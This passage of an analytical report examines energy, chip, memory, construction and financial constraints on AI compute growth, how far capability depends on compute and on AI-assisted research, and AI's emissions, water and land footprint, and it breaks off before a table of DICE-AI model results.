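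Electricity use has grown more slowly than computing capacity because chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than in 2024 and 1.7% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. With the gain in efficiency, this implies that AI computing roughly doubled, which is not far from Epoch AI's estimate that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

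Efficiency gains have not reduced AI's total energy use. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but more people use AI, and they use it for tasks that need more energy. Generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

In its latest projection, the World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the IEA expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, which is growth of about 16% a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the agency expected AI-focused use to triple between 2025 and 2030, growing 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If the energy efficiency of chips keeps improving by 40% a year, AI computing would grow 1.75-fold a year and double every 15 months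 instead of every nine. The IEA therefore expects growth to slow markedly, partly because of equipment shortages.

### Grid connections and turbines

More than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large customers are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). The IEA estimates that annual spending on grids, now $400 billion, would have to rise by about half to meet demand in 2030.

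Power equipment is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the NYU research institute DRI, reports that the wait for a transformer in the United States has grown from two to two and a half years to four or five. The utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centres.

Many developers have responded by planning their own gas plants. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that by August 2026 the IEA had counted about 180 gigawatts of planned American gas plants linked to data centres. That is almost as much gas capacity as the European Union has.

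Most of the gas capacity planned at data centre sites will probably not be running soon. Earlier in the year, only about a fifth of the American projects with on-site gas plants had begun clearing land or building, and the IEA expected 15–27 gigawatts of such plants worldwide by 2030. To stay reliable, a data centre without a grid connection needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, and the extra turbines come from the same overstretched factories.

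Batteries also smooth out an AI data centre's demand, which can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. They could let an operator connect to the grid sooner by accepting a connection that may be interrupted at busy times.

Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck for AI than people think. One reason to agree is that power is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and needs 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Building a gas plant to supply it, even with carbon capture, would cost up to $4,000 per chip, and running the plant would cost about $2,000 more. Together, these would add up to about 20% to the cost of the chip. Epoch AI expected the figure to reach 40% by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper per calculation faster than they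 were getting more energy-efficient. AI companies can therefore afford to pay much more for power than most other customers.

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, an article in Works in Progress magazine, argues that America has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to data centres.

The best evidence that limits are slowing the build-out is the number of delayed and cancelled projects. According to NYU DRI, nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, mainly for lack of power equipment. But developers plan more than they build. The IEA notes that the plans in Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed the peak demand those grids can support, and that some of this capacity will never be built. A cancelled plan may therefore not reduce the total capacity built.

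Chip sales are a better test. Chips lose value quickly, so companies that could not power them would eventually buy fewer, but sales are still growing 2.5-fold a year. The test is imperfect because a chip may sit unused for months waiting for power. The evidence so far supports Epoch AI's view of the total build-out, though the delays show that power can limit where and when companies build.

### Packaging and memory

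An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly. Joining them is called advanced packaging, and both the packaging and the memory have been scarce for years.

Packaging capacity has expanded fast. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could package 14,000–15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) a month in December 2023, and planned to reach 33,000–35,000 a month by December 2024. Memory is a more recent problem. The IEA reported in 2026 that a memory shortage had developed within six months, and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory makers have raised output for AI partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory, so buyers of other electronics bear some of the cost.

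Better chips also get more computing out of the scarce parts. When the total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled, the number of chips rose by only about 65%. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

The supply of processors has been less of a problem, because AI used only a small share of chipmakers' capacity. Epoch AI estimated that the two million H100 chips expected in 2024 would use about 5% of the capacity of the TSMC process that makes them. If all of TSMC's advanced lines made AI chips until 2030, total computing power would be about ten times Epoch AI's central projection. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that tenfold margin would last only two and a half years.

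After that, more processors would require new factories, which take four or five years to build. If demand kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be 40 to 100 times larger by the time a factory opened. No company could sensibly build enough capacity for that, so chip output will have to grow more slowly at some point, even if no physical resource runs out.

### Construction times

Epoch AI has argued that longer projects would soon slow the growth of computing. Its estimates of lead times, from planning a project to using it, include the following.

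| What a developer has to do | Investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch AI assumed that investors would expand in steps and wait to see the returns on each one, so longer lead times would slow growth. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing equipment at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

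There is little sign of this slowdown yet, and some projects have gone faster than expected. According to the same article, Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would open in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking puts its completion in 2028. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was supposed to reach 1.2 gigawatts by 2026. In November its computers could draw 824 megawatts, or probably 1.0–1.15 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads.

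Developers save time by opening a site's buildings one by one, and they can apply for permits before they have the money. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal.

Investors also did not wait for the new sites to show a return. The IEA expected five large technology companies to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026, well before most of those sites could do so. The lead-time argument depends on cautious investors, so it would apply again if they became cautious.

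### Money

Epoch AI found that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion over the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year before. All five companies remained profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life, even though the companies pay for construction up front.

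A company can spend more than it earns by borrowing or selling new shares. The five hyperscalers raised about $255 billion this way in 2026 up to early June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports. Epoch AI examined Anthropic's build-out in August 2026 and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the first limit to stop computing growth.

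That conclusion may hold for a year or two, but the trends could not continue much longer. If spending kept growing by 70% a year and cash flow by 23%, outside investors would have to cover over a quarter of all spending one year after it overtook cash flow, and nearly half after two years.

The IEA warns that the pace of building is now sensitive to what investors expect from AI. Shares linked to AI fell sharply in November 2026. When the IEA reported that month, a fund that holds neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing, had lost more than 43% since the start of the year. A broader fund of data-centre companies was up by more than 9%, so investors had not turned against data centres in general. But a fall as large as the neocloud fund's makes it harder for neoclouds that depend on selling shares or borrowing to finance their next data centre.

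### What has become of Epoch's 2024 forecast

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined four constraints to see whether the compute used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

| Constraint | Largest training run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
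|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts of power. The run would use 5,000 times as much computation as the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 megawatts. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, calculations with shorter numbers to halve the energy again, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama 3.1 used. Chip efficiency has improved faster than the 28% a year Epoch AI assumed. At 40% a year, the same run would need about 3 gigawatts, a little more than the largest site now planned.

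The forecast was also far too low on supply. It put the capacity of AI data centres in the United States at about 30 gigawatts by 2030, but the world as a whole had reached that level by the end of 2025. Estimates of the American share range from half to nearly three-quarters (the higher from the Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so the United States already had 15–22 gigawatts.

The run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. It had more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If the total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 100 million in early 2028, two years ahead of schedule.

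Epoch AI's assumption that a developer could use about 80% of its chip capacity for training was too optimistic. It later estimated that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. If training runs grow fourfold a year, a developer that could use only a third of its capacity for training would reach a given run size about eight months later than one that could use 80%.

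**Data.** The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion, some 30 times as many. Under a widely used rule, a model should grow in proportion to its training data, so 30 times the data would mean a model 30 times as large and 900 times the compute. That is about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half of the target. Epoch AI thought images, audio and video could roughly triple the data, and that AI-written text might add much more.

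The data limit is the least tested part of the forecast. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list, for Grok 4, used less than a hundredth of the compute at which text would run out. Data could still be the first limit reached, because the low end of Epoch AI's range for it is below the target.

**Latency.** Communication delays limit the size of a training run because, after the model processes each batch of text, all the chips must share their results before the next step can start. If an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre links the data centres, the signals for one step take about 0.11 seconds, since light in fibre travels at two-thirds of its speed in empty space. That allows 240 million steps in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per step, the model could process about 10^16 tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Delays between chips inside a data centre set a lower cap, but even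 the lowest estimate of that cap is 15 times the target.

The forecast was too pessimistic about power and chips. But if training compute had kept growing fourfold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, somebody would by now have trained a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists none. Such a run may exist, since developers publish little about their training. They may also prefer to use their compute for experiments and for serving customers, especially if better methods get more from a smaller run.

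### Limits or delays

In World3, growth ends because it uses up resources that don't recover with time, such as ore or fertile soil. None of the shortages in AI is like this, because factories can make more turbines, transformers and memory chips, and all of these factories have raised output or are trying to. The IEA thinks shortages make very fast growth less likely in the next few years, but investment in relieving them could push electricity use above the IEA's projection after 2030.

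Opposition to data centres is a partial exception, since money and time may not remove it. The Carnegie Endowment lists politics, permits and the grid among the constraints that are tightening in the United States. But developers can build elsewhere, and the Gulf states are offering them energy and capital.

Even temporary shortages can slow growth permanently if supply can't expand as fast as demand. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used somewhat under 200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. If that grew by 50% every year, it would match the world's current annual electricity use in 12 or 13 years. Long before then, even without a fuel shortage, the growth of AI's power use would have to fall towards the rate at which people can build power stations.

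The diversion of capital to mining in World3 can also be compared with spending on AI, which is taking a growing share of output. According to Epoch AI, investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom. If it grew by 70% a year, in about five years it would match the country's total investment today.

The AI build-out only partly resembles World3, where mining needs more and more capital to produce the same amount of ore. Spending by the big five grows 1.7-fold a year while the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold, so each unit of computing costs about a third less every year. Depletion would raise that cost. The comparison is rough, because the five companies also build warehouses and offices, and other companies buy chips too. The share is rising because companies want much more computing, and they could choose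 to stop buying more.

The danger of a crash comes when the build-out stops growing. If AI equipment wears out at 25% a year, as Wachter and Wachter assumed, and the stock grows by 70% a year, replacement takes only a quarter to a third of total spending, and expansion takes the rest. If customers wanted less AI than companies had built for and the stock stopped growing, orders for chips, transformers and turbines would fall by two-thirds or more, just as the factories that suppliers are now building to end the shortages began to open. That would be an overshoot caused by late information about demand. Suppliers would suffer most, while existing data centres could keep running for as long as their equipment lasted.

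## How much AI capability depends on more compute and energy

Growth in AI computing will have to slow towards the rate at which people can build power stations and chip factories. Progress in AI capability might slow by much less, because developers keep getting more out of the same chips and electricity. It is harder to tell whether they could keep doing this without adding compute, since they use a great deal of compute to find each improvement.

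### Calculation, methods and price

Each year's new chips do about 40% more calculation per joule, so efficiency doubles every two years. Ordinary chips could become at most about 190 times as efficient as today's best, a limit they would reach in about 16 years at that pace.

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025) estimates this reduction at about sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold.

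The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year. It measures the least compute that any later model needed to match a level of capability some model had already reached. Followers can copy proven methods and train on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had nobody to follow. Developers at the frontier have nobody to copy, so the lower estimates are a better guide to how far capability could rise on fixed compute.

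The price of a given level of performance falls even faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that it drops five- to tenfold a year. The paper gets its threefold figure for algorithmic progress by removing the effects of competition between sellers and of cheaper hardware from that drop. Because the fall in price already includes the gains from chips and methods, multiplying all three together would count those gains twice.

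Training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also improve sixfold in a year, the combined effect equals a 30-fold rise in compute with the old methods. The table shows how much of this growth would remain if physical inputs stopped growing but methods kept improving.

| What happens to the largest training runs | Effective growth a year, methods improving threefold | Effective growth a year, methods improving sixfold |
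|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing fivefold | 15-fold (3.9 doublings) | 30-fold (4.9 doublings) |
| Power stays fixed, chips improve 40% | 4.2-fold (2.1 doublings) | 8.4-fold (3.1 doublings) |
| Compute stays fixed | 3-fold (1.6 doublings) | 6-fold (2.6 doublings) |

Each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute used, as ChinaTalk points out, so the number of doublings is the better guide to the pace of progress. By that measure, holding the power supply constant would slow progress to between a half and two-thirds of its present pace, and holding compute constant would slow it to between two-fifths and a half. For the same reason, a developer that lost half its compute would fall only about two and a half months behind at 30-fold annual growth.

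Comparison with the human brain also suggests that training methods could become much more efficient. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 1.3 × 10^10 joules in its first 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, which at a trillion operations per joule would use about 5 × 10^14 joules, or 40,000 times as much. The comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because the brain starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and Grok 4 has read vastly more than any person. But if chips and methods together kept improving energy efficiency 8.4-fold a year, they would close a 40,000-fold gap in five years.

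### Pretraining loss

In the first stage of training, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers track it by the loss,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.80 to 45%.

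*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports this figure for the company's models on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. Pachocki proposed that AI companies use the measure to agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models better.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluator METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the old rate and under nine months at the new one.

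Steady growth in compute should not produce such a curve. Under the usual scaling law, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each improvement is smaller than the last. OpenAI must have increased compute much faster than before, found better methods, or both. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company mainly credits its long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly automation. This does not show how much of the gain would have come without the extra compute.

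The bend in the curve may also come partly from how it was measured. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact, but thezvi doubts it, and a change of tokens in 2024 would not by itself explain a break in 2026.

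In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's own loss curve but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

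| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose a lot from GPT-4o to o3 while loss barely changed, and GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but not the highest score. This is good evidence that capability can grow without better pretraining, but not that it can grow without more compute, because reinforcement learning also takes compute and models like o1 and o3 use more of it on each answer.

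Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which came out in 2025. He also says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute are usually too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute used for recent models more than for older ones, methods have been improving even faster than those estimates suggest.

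But his figures cover only the final training runs. The experiments that produced the better methods also used compute, which he still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### The length of tasks

METR also tracks AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching 27 hours.

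METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete are very uncertain. In January, 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. Changing the set of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, according to Understanding AI.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score all of them, that mistakes have minor consequences, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. In the November update, METR also tried tasks that need judgement. AI models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

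Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares projections of the task lengths AI can handle, based on METR's tests, with records from inside AI companies. In those records, at an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, with Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The projected lengths are 33 to 41 times longer. A 40-fold gap is five or six doublings, so on its own it would delay the trend by less than two years. The more serious finding is that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

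None of these measurements holds compute fixed, so they cannot show how task lengths would grow without more of it, but the timing of the acceleration offers a clue. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose almost twice as fast after that date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the acceleration in three of four measures. Progress has been steady on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. That may be because developers have not trained for such conditions, but it would also fit the idea that recent gains depend on using more compute on each problem.

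Developers can get a large one-time boost by moving compute from one use to another. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training run, its share can grow 50-fold before it reaches half, but after that the compute it uses can grow little faster than the run itself. *METR Time Horizons* contains a forecast from early 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more slowly for this reason. The doubling time was about 3.5 months then and 3.6 months in November, so no slowdown had appeared.

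### AI that improves AI

If AI systems did AI research, better methods might arrive faster even on fixed hardware. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and takes some part in over 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. They did best at monitoring training runs, succeeding 79% of the time, but succeeded only 35% of the time at launching them.

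METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI).

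Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the most important conclusion here. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up.

Anthropic's staff now merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that this implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. If eight times the code comes with only about twice the progress, something other than writing code must be holding research back, and compute for experiments is the obvious candidate. OpenAI's researchers seem to agree. When they were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the typical answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff, so they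 valued a given share of compute more than the same share of staff.

The formula for an economy with a fixed energy supply can also describe AI research, with experiments in place of energy. If compute makes up half the cost of research and the elasticity of substitution between experiments and researchers (σ) is 0.5, an unlimited number of free AI researchers could at most double the pace of research. If σ is 0.8, they could raise it at most 16-fold. Today's twofold speed-up is compatible with either value.

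Better methods loosen this constraint, because an experiment of a given size needs less compute every year. They help less if researchers have to test ideas at full scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% of compute in a small training run and 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. Improvements like that would be worth less if runs stopped growing. Davidson expects this effect to be small, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months at whatever scale they have reached.

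*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of taking compute away from research. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean calculate from their own forecasts that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid improvement of AI by AI, by about a year. If they are right, cutting research compute to about a quarter would slow research considerably but not stop it.

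So far, AI seems to have sped up research mostly by doing the engineering. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. As Newsroom America reports, the technique is harder to apply to work whose success takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

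### Why early data cannot show a plateau

An S-curve fitted to AI's progress will always predict a plateau, because the curve has one built in. The fit is informative only if the data can show how high the plateau is. Suppose that task length starts at one hour and doubles every four months at first. On the logistic curve, the length after t years is

A = K/(1 + (K − 1)/8^t)

where K is the ceiling in hours.

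| Ceiling (hours) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 39 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 60 | 339 |
| None | 8.0 | 64 | 512 |

After a year, growth curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours differ by about 6%. METR's range for a single model ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to distinguish the two curves. A quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only about 10% below the pure exponential. The ceiling can be estimated from the data only once growth has clearly begun to slow.

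An apparent slowdown doesn't always mean that progress is nearing a limit. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later. An S-curve fitted to those years would have predicted a plateau at about 0.9, but the loss has since fallen below 0.8.

Some AI benchmark scores level off because of limits in the test rather than in the models. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Scores can't rise much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, as Understanding AI explains.

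Curve fits that predict acceleration have the same weakness. Epoch AI compared how well eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a definite date, predicted later results. Several of the accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. None of the eight was an S-curve, so the comparison provides no evidence about where progress might level off.

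### The rebound effect

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. Because the energy needed for a given AI task falls at least tenfold a year, these data centres did at least 15 times as much AI work as in 2024, measured by a fixed task.

Whether a saving lowers total use depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose that the price of a task falls in line with its energy, and that a 1% fall in price raises the number of tasks by η%. When energy per task falls tenfold, total energy use changes by a factor of

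10^(η − 1)

If η is 0.5, total use falls by about two-thirds. If η is 1, it stays the same, and if η is about 1.2, it rises by 50%, as it did in 2025. The true response to price was probably weaker, because demand also grew as models became able to do new things and many more people started using them.

OpenAI's researchers show how quickly people find uses for more AI. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use was $23,000, more than double the September figure. Growth of 62% a month would be more than 300-fold in a year, so it can't last long, but it gives little sign that demand is nearly satisfied.

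The rebound effect makes it unlikely that efficiency alone will keep AI clear of energy limits. As long as computing is profitable, companies use each saving to do more of it, and total power use keeps rising towards whatever limit there is. But the effect depends on more power being available. If AI's electricity supply stopped growing, extra demand would raise the price of power instead of its use, and efficiency gains would still allow more computing. At today's rates of improvement in chips and methods, developers could then train models with the equivalent of four to eight times as much compute each year on the same power. Each use of AI would still need electricity, so the amount of work AI did could grow only as fast as the energy per task fell.

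## Models of AI growth with emissions and delayed feedback

AI's power use can keep rising even as chips and methods improve, and much of that power comes from coal and gas. In World3, pollution ended growth in several runs with plentiful resources, partly because the damage came long after the emissions that caused it. Researchers have added AI to several models of the climate and the economy, and in most of them AI adds to warming without ending growth.

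### What AI emits

Most published emissions figures cover all data centres, which run websites, payments and company databases as well as AI. According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, data centres cause about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year through the electricity they use, roughly 0.5% of emissions from energy. *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, from the insurer Allianz, gives 286 million tonnes for 2025 because it uses a higher figure for electricity and adds 66 million tonnes for construction and making hardware.

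Estimates of emissions from AI alone vary widely. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025) gives 33 to 80 million tonnes for 2025. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to add a total of 1.7 billion tonnes between 2025 and 2030, or roughly 300 million a year, according to Axios' *IMF study shows concern — but not panic — over AI's climate toll* (2025).

Companies publish too little to settle these differences. Harvard researchers had to model the electricity use of 403 large American data centres, and estimated that the centres emitted 28.3 million tonnes in the year to April 2025. This was two to three times what earlier studies had found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Magnitude of U.S. data center pollution estimated as climate talks address AI* (2026).

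Everyday use of AI matters more for emissions than training does. In *The Climate Cost of the AI Revolution*, Wim Vanderbauwhede estimated that training emissions would stay relatively small in a modest growth scenario with a hundred very popular AI services. The United Nations University later put everyday use at 80–90% of AI's energy demand, so future emissions depend heavily on how much people use AI. They also depend on how clean the electricity is. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a race between the electricity use of AI-focused data centres, which forecasters expect to more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030, and the falling emissions of power grids.

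### Water and land

The United Nations University's *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) projects that by 2030 data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, with a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres and a land footprint of more than 14,500 square kilometres. The land footprint includes power plants, reservoirs and mines as well as the data centres.

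The 945 terawatt-hours covers all data centres and matches the IEA's April 2025 projection for the whole industry, which MIT also cites. Some news reports took it to be AI's own use, an easy mistake to make from the press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), which describes "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence". The Mail & Guardian reports that AI's share would be 40% in 2030, or 378 terawatt-hours. If water and land are divided in the same proportion, AI would account for about 3.7 trillion litres and 5,800 square kilometres.

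The water estimate is also disputed. Allianz expects data centres to need 1.3 to 1.8 trillion litres in 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres emitting more CO2 than thought, study shows*. Aczel and colleagues' figure is five to seven times as high, perhaps because it includes the water that power stations use.

Neither the water footprint nor the land footprint is close to a global limit. The 9.3 trillion litres of water is about 0.2% of the roughly 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water that people withdraw each year. If data centres' water use grew 15% a year, roughly the rate the IEA projects for their electricity use, it would take about 43 years to match today's total withdrawals. The land footprint is about 1% of the world's built-up area.

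Local limits are much closer. Data centres used 21% of Ireland's electricity in 2023, and companies' plans to build in Uruguay and Mexico during severe droughts led to protests, according to The Nation Thailand's *AI boom could strain global water and power supplies by 2030* (2026). The same article gives an example of the pattern Meadows and colleagues warned about, in which relieving one limit brings another closer. Replacing coal with bioenergy would cut carbon emissions by 70% but multiply the water footprint by 30 and the land footprint by 100.

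### A climate–economy model with AI

Nordhaus, who criticised World3 for leaving out technical progress, later built the widely used DICE model. In it, the economy emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming reduces economic output. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to the 2023 version of DICE in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* and named the result DICE-AI.

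In DICE-AI, AI speeds up technical progress, although new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. It also automates work, which raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Both make the economy grow faster. Emissions are

E = (1 − Ω)(sK + zA)

where K is ordinary capital, A is AI capital, s and z are the emissions from each dollar of them, and Ω is the fraction of emissions that AI applications save, for example by running power grids more efficiently. AI capital emits more per dollar because data centres use so much energy.

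AI also helps people adapt to climate change, for example through better flood warnings. With T as the warming in °C and A₀ as the initial stock of AI capital, the share of output lost to climate damage is

D = 0.00347 · T² · [0.58 + 0.42(A₀/A)^0.17]

Warming of 3 °C reduces output by 3.1% without AI, but would reduce it by 1.8% with unlimited AI capital. Because the exponent is 0.17, AI capital has to grow about 54-fold to deliver half of this reduction in damage. Ye and colleagues assume that AI capital will grow this much by 2050.

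They modeled one case in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which its effect resembles that of an industrial revolution. The table gives the results under today's weak climate policies.

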